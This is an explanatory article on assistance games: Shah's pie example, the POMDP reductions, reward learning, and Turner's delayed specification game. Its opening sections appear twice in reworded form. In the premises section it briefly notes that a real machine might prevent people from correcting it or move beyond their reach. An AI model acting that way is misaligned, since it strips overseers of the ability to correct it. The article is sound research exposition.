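# Assistance games in which the human's reward is revealed only later

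## Acting before the goal is known: the background

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which an assistant helps a human without knowing, at the start, what the human wants. The human's reward function scores both players by assigning a number to each outcome according to how much the human likes it, but only the human knows this function. Researchers in artificial intelligence use these games to study how a machine should behave when nobody has been able to write down its goal in advance. In the games covered here, the assistant must start work before it knows what the human wants, and it expects to find out only later.

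*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Rohin Shah and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office and cannot be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, and a guess would probably be wrong, but the crust is the same for all three. As Shah described the solution on the podcast TalkRL, the robot makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks which filling she wants and then adds it. The plan is intuitive, but explaining exactly why it is better than the alternatives requires a formal model, and one common design for a helpful machine cannot produce it.

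### States, rewards and plans

The usual model of planning over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. An agent takes an action in a state, the action leads to a new state, and the agent collects a reward (Dylan Hadfield-Menell, interviewed in Filan 2021). A state s is a full description of the situation, such as "crust made, no filling, Alice out". The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. The reward function R(s) assigns a number to each state, though in some versions the number also depends on the actions. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions.

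Later rewards count for less. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward by a factor of γ for each step of delay. The value of a policy from a starting state s₀ is then the expected discounted sum of rewards:

V^π(s₀) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]

Here E stands for the average over everything that chance may do. An optimal policy is one with the highest value.

In the pie example, suppose that γ is 0.9 and the three fillings are equally likely. The robot has ingredients for only one pie. The right pie brings a single reward of 1 when it is ready, and a wrong one brings nothing. Making the crust, asking the question and adding the filling take one step each, and Alice gets home at step 2.

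| Plan | Pie ready at step | Chance of the right filling | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the crust, guess the filling | 2 | 1/3 | 0.27 |
| Wait for Alice, ask, then make crust and filling | 5 | 1 | 0.59 |
| Make the crust, wait, ask, add the filling | 4 | 1 | 0.66 |

A robot that knew Alice's taste from the start would have the right pie ready at step 2, for a value of 0.81. Not knowing her taste therefore lowers the value by at least 0.15, and making the crust while waiting adds about 0.07. Waiting has no value in itself here, so the robot should guess if one filling has a probability above 0.81. Even with three equally likely fillings, guessing is better once Alice is more than ten steps away.

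The robot in the pie problem cannot see Alice's taste, so the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) rather than an MDP. In a POMDP, the agent receives observations that may give evidence about the unseen part of the state. It can summarize this evidence in a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in. Its policy depends on the history of observations or on the belief, since it cannot see the full state. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, point out that MDPs have efficient solution methods, whereas solving POMDPs is in general PSPACE-hard. In practice, this means the work may grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

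### Where assistance games came from

In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) model assistance as a "hidden-goal MDP". At the start of an episode, the person picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to find on a computer. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but not the goal. The two take turns, and the assistant tries to maximise the total reward as the person would count it. The person's policy is fixed. It gives the probability of each action for each state and goal, and it need not be optimal. Fern and colleagues describe the model as a set of MDPs, one for each goal, that share the same states. The assistant is in one of these MDPs but cannot tell which. They tested such assistants with people in two game-like environments and a folder-navigation tool, and found that the assistants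 saved users substantial effort with modest computation.

Two years later, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treated the human as a player in the game rather than as part of the environment. It started from inverse reinforcement learning, a family of techniques that infer a reward function from someone's behaviour by assuming that the behaviour is roughly optimal. This approach has two flaws. First, if a robot learns from watching a person's mornings that the person wants coffee, and adopts that reward function as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective reward for the human. The second flaw is more fundamental. Someone who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches teaches it poorly, and a person who knows that the robot is learning has reason to behave differently, for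 example by explaining or by pointing out where the spare coffee is. The human's strategy must therefore be solved for too, which is important for understanding why a human would delay saying what they want.

Their definition survives almost unchanged in recent work such as Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*. An assistance game consists of:

- a set of world states s, a set of human actions aᴴ and a set of assistant actions aᴬ;
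- a transition function T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴬ), so that both players can move the world;
- a set of reward parameters θ, and a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ) that depends on them;
- a prior, which is the probability distribution from which chance draws θ and the first state;
- a discount rate γ.

In the pie example, θ is the filling Alice wants. It is drawn at random once and never changes. Both players know the prior, but only the human observes θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, see each other's choices and earn the same reward. The assistant's policy can depend on all the states and actions so far, but not on θ or a running total of the reward, since seeing that total could reveal θ.

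The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (CHAI, 2020) treats "assistance game" as the newer name for a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game, but Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the latter is only the simplest case of a wider class. The wider usage is more convenient because later variants change what each player can see. Most examples in the decade after Fern and colleagues were very small. Laidlaw and colleagues count around ten possible reward parameters or fewer in earlier experiments, compared with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in their own game, in which an assistant helps to build houses in Minecraft. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games in which the players meet repeatedly and the assistant sees only the human's actions.

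In 2021, Hadfield-Menell said that assistance games are mainly a tool for analysis. They show what a good solution would look like and where a design is brittle. He did not think that building then-current systems as solutions to such games would by itself do much to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Shah made a similar point about the 2020 paper, saying that it examines whether the optimal assistant is the one people want but does not address how to obtain one.

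### Fixing the human's policy

A game with two players is awkward to solve, because the best policy for each depends on the policy of the other. But if the human's policy πᴴ is given, as it is for Fern and colleagues, only the assistant's policy remains to be chosen. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah's group with the general result that finding the assistant's best response to a fixed human policy is the same as solving a POMDP.

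The construction is short. Take as the state of the POMDP the pair (s, θ), of which the assistant sees only s. When the assistant acts, the human acts too, with probabilities that πᴴ supplies, so the human's choice can be averaged out of the transition function:

T′(s′, θ | s, θ, aᴬ) = Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴬ)

The sum runs over the human's possible actions, and θ is the same on both sides because it never changes. The reward function gets the same treatment. After each step the assistant observes the new state and what the human did, and it revises its belief b by Bayes' rule:

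b′(θ) ∝ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) · b(θ)

A reward parameter gains probability if it made the human's action likely. While Alice is at the office, her behavior looks the same to the robot whichever pie she wants, so the factor πᴴ is equal for all three fillings and the belief stays at one third each. When the robot asks, her policy is to name the filling she wants, so πᴴ is zero for the other two and the robot learns which one she wants. Human actions are evidence about θ only to the extent that πᴴ varies with it. An assistant with the wrong πᴴ will also form wrong beliefs, however well it plans.

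Hidden-goal problems are no easier than general POMDPs in the worst case, though they look much easier because the only hidden part of the state is the goal, which stays fixed. Fern and colleagues proved that deciding whether the assistant can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, even if the world itself is deterministic. Their proof uses problems that they acknowledge are peculiar, in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until the end of the episode, when it is too late for the assistant to use the information.

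Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have a separate reduction that does not hold the human's policy fixed. They imagine a coordinator who picks policies for both players before the human learns θ, and show that the coordinator's problem is also a POMDP, with one state for each pair of world state and reward parameter. Solving it gives the best pair of policies. They acknowledge that it is less clear how this result applies to real people, who have not agreed on a code with their assistant beforehand.

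### Assistance and reward learning

A more familiar design has two modules, one that works out what people want and another that acts on the result. Shah calls this reward learning, and inverse reinforcement learning is one example. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a researcher's recollection of the period, describes a naive version that people had in mind for advanced AI, which was to infer a reward function from a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then train a system to maximise it.

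The first module can output a probability distribution over θ instead of a single estimate, and the second module then maximises expected reward under that distribution. If no more information about θ will arrive, the assistant should act as though the average reward function were the true one. This is because its path through the states cannot depend on θ, so the average over θ can be taken state by state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a result of this kind and illustrate it with a robot that watches a human make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Suppose the human makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. If the robot sees two staples, its average for θ is 1/6,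 so it makes 90 staples for an expected reward of 75, compared with 50 for the mixed batch.

The robot's output in this example is worth 66.7 on average over all values of θ, compared with 50 if there were no demonstration and 67.8 if the robot knew θ exactly. Splitting the job does no harm here, because the robot had nothing useful to do before the demonstration and nothing to learn after it.

The pie is different on both counts. If the second module assigns each filling a probability of one third, the average reward function makes every finished pie worth 1/3. That function gives no reason to leave the crust unfilled, and delay reduces the reward, so the module guesses, which gives the 0.27 in the table. Running the learning module to completion first gives 0.59, with the robot idle until Alice is home. Alternating the two, with a little learning, a little acting and then a fresh plan,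 also fails. When the crust is made and Alice is still out, a planner that treats its current belief as final guesses immediately, because in its model the same guess later would earn less. The best plan, "add whichever filling Alice names", is a rule from answers to actions, and a planner whose model contains no future answers cannot form such a rule. In the POMDP, asking is an action and the answer is an observation that the plan can branch on.

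On TalkRL, Shah named two more advantages of an assistant that plans as well as estimating θ. An assistant that only estimates θ might ask what colour Alice would paint her house, or where she would hide if aliens landed, since both are facts about her preferences. One that also plans can see that these questions are unlikely to matter, and can wait to ask them until they do. This criticism seems to me to apply only to some reward learners.

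## Acting before the goal is known: the background

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which an assistant helps a human without knowing at the start what the human wants. The human's reward function scores both players by assigning a number to each outcome according to how much the human likes it, but only the human knows this function. Artificial intelligence researchers use these games to study how a machine should behave when nobody has been able to write down its goal in advance. In the games covered here, the assistant must start work before it knows what the human wants, and it expects to find out only later.

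*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, describes a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, and a guess would probably be wrong, but the crust is the same for all three. In the solution Shah described on the podcast TalkRL, the robot makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks which filling she wants and then adds it. The plan is intuitive, but explaining exactly why it beats the alternatives takes a formal model, and one common design for a helpful machine cannot produce it at all.

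### States, rewards and plans

The usual model of planning over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. As Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who helped develop assistance games, summarised it in an interview with Filan (2021), an agent takes an action in a state, moves to a new state and collects a reward. A state s is a full description of the situation, such as "crust made, no filling, Alice out". The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The reward function R(s) assigns a number to each state, though in some versions the number also depends on the actions. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions.

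Later rewards count for less. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward by a factor of γ for each step of delay. The value of a policy from a starting state s₀ is then the expected discounted sum of rewards:

V^π(s₀) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]

Here E stands for the average over everything that chance may do. An optimal policy is one with the highest value.

To illustrate this with the pie, suppose γ is 0.9 and the three fillings are equally likely. The robot has ingredients for only one pie. The right pie brings a single reward of 1 when it is ready, and a wrong one brings nothing. Making the crust, asking the question and adding the filling each take one step, and Alice gets home at step 2.

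| Plan | Pie ready at step | Chance of the right filling | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the crust, guess the filling | 2 | 1/3 | 0.27 |
| Wait for Alice, ask, then make crust and filling | 5 | 1 | 0.59 |
| Make the crust, wait, ask, add the filling | 4 | 1 | 0.66 |

A robot that knew Alice's taste from the start would have the right pie ready at step 2, for a value of 0.81. Not knowing her taste therefore lowers the value by about 0.15, and making the crust while waiting adds about 0.07. Waiting has no value in itself in this calculation. If one filling had a probability above 0.81, the robot should guess, and even with three equally likely fillings, guessing is better once Alice is more than ten steps away.

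The pie problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) rather than an MDP, because the robot cannot observe Alice's taste. In a POMDP, the agent receives observations that may carry evidence about the unseen part of the state. It can summarize this evidence as a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in. Its policy depends on the history of observations or on the belief, since it cannot see the state itself. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, point out that MDPs have efficient solution methods, whereas solving POMDPs is in general PSPACE-hard. In practice, this means the work may grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

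### Where assistance games came from

In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) model helping someone as a "hidden-goal MDP". At the start of an episode, the person picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to find on a computer. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but not the goal. The two take turns, and the assistant tries to maximise the total reward as the person would count it. The person's policy is fixed in the model. It gives the probability of each action for each state and goal, and it need not be optimal. Fern and colleagues describe the problem as a set of MDPs, one for each goal, that share the same states. The assistant is in one of them but cannot tell which. They tested such assistants in two game-like environments with human subjects and in a tool for navigating folders,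 and found that the assistants saved users substantial effort with modest computation.

Two years later, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) modelled the human as a player rather than as part of the environment. It builds on inverse reinforcement learning, a family of techniques that infer a reward function from someone's behaviour by assuming that the behaviour is more or less optimal. A robot that watches a person's mornings can learn that the person wants coffee, but if it adopts the reward function as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. This is easily fixed by defining the robot's objective as reward for the human. The assumption of optimal behaviour is a deeper problem. Someone who just makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches teaches it poorly, and a person who knows that the robot is learning has reason to behave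 differently, for example by explaining or by pointing out where the spare coffee is. The human's strategy is therefore something to solve for, which matters for explaining why a human would delay saying what they want.

Their definition survives almost unchanged in recent work such as that of Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*. An assistance game consists of:

- a set of world states s, a set of human actions aᴴ and a set of assistant actions aᴬ;
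- a transition function T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴬ), so that both players can move the world;
- a set of reward parameters θ, and a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ) that depends on them;
- a prior, which is the probability distribution from which chance draws θ and the first state;
- a discount rate γ.

For the pie, θ is the filling that Alice wants. θ is drawn once from a prior that both players know, and it never changes. Only the human observes it. At each step both players see the state, choose their actions, see each other's choices and earn the same reward. The assistant's policy can depend on all the states and actions so far, but not on θ or on a running score, since a visible score could reveal θ.

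The terminology took a while to settle. CHAI (2020), the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, treats "assistance game" as the newer name for a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is only the simplest base case of a wider class. The wider usage is more convenient because later variants change who sees what. Experiments stayed very small for years. Laidlaw and colleagues count about ten or fewer possible reward parameters in earlier studies, compared with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in their own game, in which an assistant helps build houses in Minecraft. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated games in which the assistant sees only the human's actions.

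Hadfield-Menell said in 2021 that assistance games are first of all a tool for analysis. They help researchers work out what a good solution would look like and where a design is brittle. He did not think that building then-current systems as solutions to such games would by itself do much to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Shah was similarly modest about the 2020 paper, in which he and his colleagues asked whether the optimal assistant is the one people want and left aside how to obtain it.

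### Fixing the human's policy

A two-player game is awkward to solve because each player's best policy depends on the other's. If the model fixes the human's policy πᴴ in advance, as Fern and colleagues do, only the assistant's policy remains to be chosen. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah's group with the general result that finding the assistant's best response to a fixed human policy is the same as solving a POMDP.

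The construction is short. Take as the state of the POMDP the pair (s, θ), of which the assistant sees only s. When the assistant acts, the human acts too, with probabilities that πᴴ supplies, and averaging over the human's choice gives a new transition function:

T′(s′, θ | s, θ, aᴬ) = Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴬ)

The sum runs over the human's possible actions, and θ is the same on both sides because it never changes. The reward function gets the same treatment. After each step the assistant observes the new state and what the human did, and it revises its belief b by Bayes' rule:

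b′(θ) ∝ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) · b(θ)

A reward parameter gains probability if it made the human's action likely. While Alice is at the office, she does the same thing, as far as the robot can tell, whichever pie she wants, so the factor πᴴ is equal for all three fillings and the belief stays at one third each. When the robot asks, her policy is to name the filling she wants, so her answer makes two of the three factors zero and the robot learns which filling it is. Human actions are evidence only to the extent that πᴴ varies with θ. A wrong πᴴ can therefore lead the assistant to wrong beliefs, however well it plans.

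Fern and colleagues proved that hidden-goal problems are, in the worst case, no easier than POMDPs in general, even though the only hidden part of the state is a single goal that never changes. Deciding whether the assistant can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete even if the world is deterministic. They acknowledge that the problems in their proof are unusual. In those problems, the person's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until the end of the episode, when it is too late for the assistant to use the information.

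Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a reduction that does not hold the human's policy fixed. They imagine a coordinator who picks policies for both players before the human learns θ, and show that the coordinator's problem is also a POMDP, with one state for each pair of world state and reward parameter. Solving it yields the best pair of policies. It is less clear how this applies to real people, since they have not agreed on a code with their assistant beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave this coordination problem to future work.

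### Assistance and reward learning

A more familiar design uses one module to work out what people want and another to act on the result. Shah calls this reward learning, and inverse reinforcement learning is one example. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a researcher's recollection of the period, describes a naive version that people had in mind for advanced AI, which was to infer a reward function from a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then train a system to maximise it.

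The learning module can output a probability distribution over θ instead of a single estimate, and the acting module then maximises expected reward under that distribution. If no more information about θ will arrive, the assistant's choices cannot depend on θ, so it should average the reward over θ in each state and act as though this average were the true reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a result of this kind and illustrate it with office supplies. A human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the human makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. If the robot sees two staples, its average for θ is 1/6, so it makes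 90 staples for an expected reward of 75, compared with 50 for the mixed batch.

In this example, the robot's output is worth 66.7 on average over all values of θ, compared with 50 if there were no demonstration and 67.8 if the robot knew θ exactly. Splitting the job does no harm because the robot had nothing useful to do before the demonstration and nothing to learn after it.

With the pie, the robot has both. If the acting module is given a belief of one third for each filling, the average reward function makes every finished pie worth 1/3. That function gives no reason to leave the crust unfilled, and delay reduces the reward, so the module guesses and gets the 0.27 in the table. Running the learning module to completion first gives 0.59, with the robot idle until Alice is home. Alternating the two, with a little learning, a little acting and then a fresh plan, also fails. When the crust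 is made and Alice is still out, a planner that treats its present belief as final compares guessing now with guessing later, and guesses now. The best plan has the form "add whichever filling Alice names", which is a rule from answers to actions, and a planner whose model contains no future answers cannot represent such a rule. In the POMDP, asking is an action like any other, and the answer is an observation on which the plan can branch.

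Shah described two more advantages on TalkRL. A household robot that only has to estimate θ might ask what colour Alice would paint her house, or where she would hide if aliens landed, since both are facts about her preferences. A robot that also plans can predict that the answers will probably never matter, and can wait to ask until they do. This advantage is weaker than the one about the pie, because a learning module that picked its questions for their effect on eventual reward would also skip such questions, though it could not put off a question until events made it relevant. The second advantage is that the assistant can learn from what people do in the middle of a task. If Alice starts to collect ingredients for a pie, the robot can fetch the mixing bowl at once, whereas a reward learner would watch her bake one pie and help with the next.

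Shah separates how people train a system from what the trained system does, and holds that learning from human feedback could produce either kind of behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues are more critical of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chat assistants on people's ratings of their responses. They argue that because the ratings usually concern a single response, the method discourages the assistant from asking a clarifying question whose benefit comes a turn later.

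Shah and colleagues also showed that reward learning is equivalent to assistance that is both communicative and two-phase. In a communicative game, the human's actions convey information but have no effect on the world. In a two-phase game, all the communication comes first, and the assistant then acts without learning anything more. A reward learning problem becomes such a game if the questions and answers are the players' moves in the first phase and the human does nothing afterwards. Conversely, the first phase of any such game changes only the assistant's belief, so a learning module can handle it. Because the assistant learns nothing more in the second phase, an acting module that maximises expected reward under that fixed belief loses nothing. Turner and colleagues' delayed specification assistance game keeps the communicative human but does not have two phases, since the human states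 the whole reward function at a random time, when the assistant is already at work.

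## The delayed specification assistance game

Turner and colleagues illustrate their game with two everyday cases. An Uber driver without a passenger has to decide where to drive before anyone has booked, and some places are better to wait in because many likely customers are within easy reach. The cooks in an empty restaurant do not know what the first customer will order, but they can heat the ovens and chop the vegetables that go into most dishes on the menu. The true objective is the passenger's route in the first case and the customer's order in the second, and it arrives in a single message at a time nobody knows in advance.

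The delayed specification assistance game is mainly meant to model machines whose designers specify a goal badly and correct it later. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), a doctoral dissertation with a chapter on the game, describes specification as a series of rounds. The designers supply a reward function, the machine optimises it, the designers notice mistakes and supply a better one, and so on. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place in an early round does little harm, but if it breaks expensive equipment, no later correction will undo the damage. The game reduces this series to a single, final correction. Turner presents it as more general than earlier work by Krakovna and colleagues, which formalised avoiding side effects as keeping the ability to pursue future goals.

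### The definition

A small example shows all the parts of the definition. An assistant starts in a hub, where the reward is 0. At each step it can stay in the hub or move to room A or room B, but it can never leave a room after entering it. With probability 0.6, room A gives a reward of 1 per step and room B gives 0. With probability 0.4, these rewards are swapped. The discount rate is 0.9. Only the human knows which room gives the reward.

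Turner and colleagues define the game as a tuple ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴬ}, T, s₀, γ, ⟨Θ, R_θ, D⟩⟩ whose parts match the two-goal example as follows.

| Part | General definition | Two-goal example |
|---|---|---|
| S | A finite set of world states | Hub, A, B |
| Aᴬ | A finite set of assistant actions | Stay, go to A, go to B |
| Aᴴ | State a whole reward function, or do nothing | State three numbers, one for each place, or do nothing |
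| T | A transition function on which the human's action has no effect | Moves from the hub always succeed, and no action leads out of a room |
| s₀ | The initial state | Hub |
| γ | A discount rate strictly between 0 and 1 | 0.9 |
| Θ | Every way of assigning a real number to each state | Every triple of numbers (hub, A, B) |
| R_θ | The reward function for θ, with R_θ(s) = θ(s) | For θ = (0, 1, 0), only A pays |
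| D | The prior, a probability distribution over Θ | (0, 1, 0) with probability 0.6 and (0, 0, 1) with probability 0.4 |

In the general assistance game, θ could be any label that picks out a reward function, such as the name of a pie filling. Here θ is the reward function itself, written as a list with one number per state. Θ is therefore enormous and includes reward functions that nobody holds, such as one that rewards broken furniture. The prior narrows it down. In the two-goal example, the prior gives all but two of the possible triples a probability of zero.

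Rewards depend only on the current state, whereas Shah's group let them depend on the players' actions as well. This is less restrictive than it looks, since a designer can often build the penalty for an action into the states. For example, driving around without a passenger uses fuel, and the state can record how full the tank is. A one-time reward, like the one for the finished pie, needs a "just finished" state that the assistant passes through in a single step. But speaking neither changes the state nor enters the reward, so under this rule the human faces no penalty for speaking, which matters for explaining why a human would wait.

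### The human's policy and the revelation time

The human in this game does not choose a strategy. Turner and colleagues fix the human's policy in advance, and it consists of silence followed by a complete statement of the reward function at a random time. Let τ be the revelation time (the letter T already stands for the transition function). At step t, with R_θ as the true reward function, their formula reads:

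πᴴ(history up to step t, R_θ) = R_θ with probability P(τ = t), and "do nothing" otherwise

Read literally, this is slightly wrong. P(τ = t) is the probability, judged from the start of the game, that the revelation comes at step t. A policy needs the probability of speaking at step t given that the human has not spoken yet, which is

h(t) = P(τ = t) / P(τ ≥ t)

Suppose the human is equally likely to reveal the reward at step 1, 2 or 3. The human should then reveal it with probability 1/3 at step 1 and, if the reward is still unrevealed, with probability 1/2 at step 2 and 1 at step 3. A probability of 1/3 at every step would leave about a 30% chance that the human never reveals the reward. This error does not affect the results of Turner and colleagues, because their proofs average over revelation times drawn from the intended distribution.

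The distribution they use most is the geometric one, P(τ = t) = (1 − p)^(t−1) · p for t = 1, 2, 3, .... Here h(t) equals p at every step, so a human who has been silent for a hundred steps is as likely to speak at the next one as a human who has just started. The average wait is 1/p steps. Turner and colleagues recommend this distribution to a designer who knows only the average wait, because it has the highest entropy of all distributions with that average and so adds the fewest assumptions. The literal reading of the formula would cause a larger error in this case. With p = 0.1, the probability of speaking would shrink from step to step, and the human would stay silent forever with a probability of about 0.36.

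It is also unclear who moves first within a step. In the formula, the history already contains the assistant's action at step t, so the assistant could not use the message until step t + 1. In their proofs, however, the assistant acts on the message from the state s_τ onwards. They also remark that if the revelation is certain to come at step 0, the assistant never follows its prefix policy, which makes sense only if the human speaks first. From here on, the human speaks when the assistant arrives in s_τ and before it acts there. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses the same order of moves, while in the original game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues the two players move at the same time. For the delayed game, the choice affects only the labelling, since letting the assistant move first is equivalent to adding 1 to τ.

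### Solutions, and why only the waiting period is left to solve

The expected reward ER(πᴬ) of an assistant policy πᴬ is its discounted sum of rewards, averaged over the reward functions in the prior, the revelation times and any randomness in the world. A solution of the game is an assistant policy that maximizes expected reward given the fixed human policy.

This is a weaker notion of solution than the best pair of policies that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for. In such a pair, each policy is a best response to the other, as Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. In a solution of the delayed game, only the assistant's policy is guaranteed to be a best response. The human's code is fixed, so that stating R means that R is the true reward function. This removes the coordination problem, but the definition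 doesn't ensure that silence is a good policy for the human.

Intuitively, once the assistant knows the reward function, it should pursue it as well as possible. Turner and colleagues prove this in Lemma 2.3, which states that if the game has a solution, it has one in which the assistant follows an optimal policy for R_θ from the moment it observes R_θ. This holds because the human states a reward function only if it is the true one, and an optimal policy by definition maximises expected return for that function.

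The proof is short because the message leaves the assistant certain of the reward function, just as Alice's answer settled the filling. After that, the human's actions neither change the state of the world nor add information. The assistant therefore faces an ordinary MDP with a known reward function, and every such MDP with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is optimal from every state. The assistant can use the same policy whatever the state when the message arrives. The lemma guarantees only that some solution has this form, because a solution could also respond badly to reward functions that the prior rules out and still have the same expected reward.

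In the two-goal example, suppose the human announces that A gives reward. If the assistant is still in the hub, it moves to A and collects 1 per step from the next step on, for a discounted return of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. If it is already in A, it stays and gets 10. If it is in B, every policy gets 0 and is therefore optimal, so following an optimal policy after the revelation does not undo the effects of the assistant's earlier actions.

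Everything that is left to decide concerns the time before the message. Turner and colleagues call this part of the assistant's policy the prefix policy: the policy restricted to histories in which the human has done nothing so far. Let V*_R(s) be the optimal value of state s under reward function R, such as the 9, 10 and 0 above. If the assistant follows a prefix policy π and then switches to an optimal policy, its expected reward is

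E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + … + γ^(τ−1)R(s_(τ−1)) + γ^τ V*_R(s_τ)]

with R drawn from the prior and the states s₀ to s_τ produced by π. The prefix policy thus affects the result in two ways, through the rewards it collects while waiting and through the state in which the revelation finds the assistant.

Before the revelation, the assistant learns nothing about θ. The human is equally likely to stay silent whatever the true reward function is, so the assistant's belief stays equal to the prior, as it did while Alice was at the office. Silence can still be informative about the revelation time. If the revelation is equally likely at steps 1, 2 and 3, two silent steps make it certain at the third, and the assistant may have reason to act differently then. The prefix policy should therefore generally depend on the current state and the step number, or on the state alone if the revelation time is geometric.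 In the two-goal example, the assistant must choose between going to A at once on a 60% chance and staying in the hub, and the better choice depends on how soon the human is likely to speak.

### The premises

Turner and colleagues concede that their human policy is simplistic, but argue that it captures many real situations. The definition depends on six premises, each of which excludes some cases.

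1. Both players see the full state of the world. This excludes an assistant that does not know whether a door is locked, as well as a human who cannot see what the assistant has done. Emmons and colleagues study games without this premise, in which each player gets only partial observations. They prove that the best assistant must sometimes take actions that leave the human less well informed than an otherwise equivalent action would, for example because this is how it can pass on something that only it knows. Nothing of the kind can happen in the delayed game, since the human speaks at a random time regardless of what they see. The premise is needed for the assistant's sake. If it could not tell which state it was in, it would still face a POMDP after learning the reward function.

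2. The human's actions do not move the world. This excludes people who work alongside the assistant, as in the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues, where both players place and break blocks. It also excludes physical intervention. The designers cannot switch the assistant off or carry it back from room B to the hub, and they have no influence on events except through the message.

3. The revelation time is independent of what happens in the game. This excludes an assistant that can ask. The pie robot had to put a question to Alice, so it is not quite an example of a delayed specification game, though it would become one if she announced the filling as she came through the door. The premise also excludes a human who speaks up on seeing something alarming, and an assistant that can hasten, delay or prevent the message. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that a real machine might stop people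 from correcting it, or go so far away that they could no longer easily reach it.

4. The assistant gets no earlier clues. This excludes most of what other assistance games are about. When a player in the Minecraft game breaks a block in a wall that the assistant has built too high, the assistant infers the right height and removes the other surplus blocks. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, too, the robot updates its belief on each human action in the light of the human's whole policy. As in other assistance games, the assistant must not see its rewards as they come in. Nor can the state of the world be evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw the initial state and θ from a joint distribution, so a kitchen full of apples could suggest an apple pie. Turner and colleagues fix the initial state and let only θ vary. Finally, a human with urgent wishes must not tend to speak sooner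 than one without them, or silence itself would be a clue.

5. The message is complete and true. This excludes vague or partial instructions, honest mistakes, lies and later changes of mind. It also assumes that the human knows their own reward function and can state it in one step, which is a great deal to ask outside small examples. The building area in the Minecraft game has 1,100 cells, each of which can hold one of ten block types (counting air), so there are 10¹¹⁰⁰ arrangements of blocks, and the human would have to give a number for each. A real player would describe the house instead, which works only if the assistant already knows how to turn a description of a house into rewards. Emmons and colleagues also add to some of their games a channel wide enough for all of the sender's private information, but the sender can use it at every step, whereas the human in the delayed game uses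 it once, at a time that neither player picks.

6. The prior is known. This excludes an assistant that is wrong about which reward functions are likely, or that has no idea. It must also know the distribution of the revelation time, which it needs in order to weigh rewards now against a good position later. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the human also uses the prior, to work out what the robot believes and choose actions accordingly. The human in the delayed game makes no such calculation, so it is enough for the assistant to know the prior. Turner and colleagues admit that it is hard to specify in practice. A wrong prior misleads the assistant only until the revelation, because an assistant that follows Lemma 2.3 will pursue even a reward function to which it had given no probability. In the two-goal example, that may already be too late.

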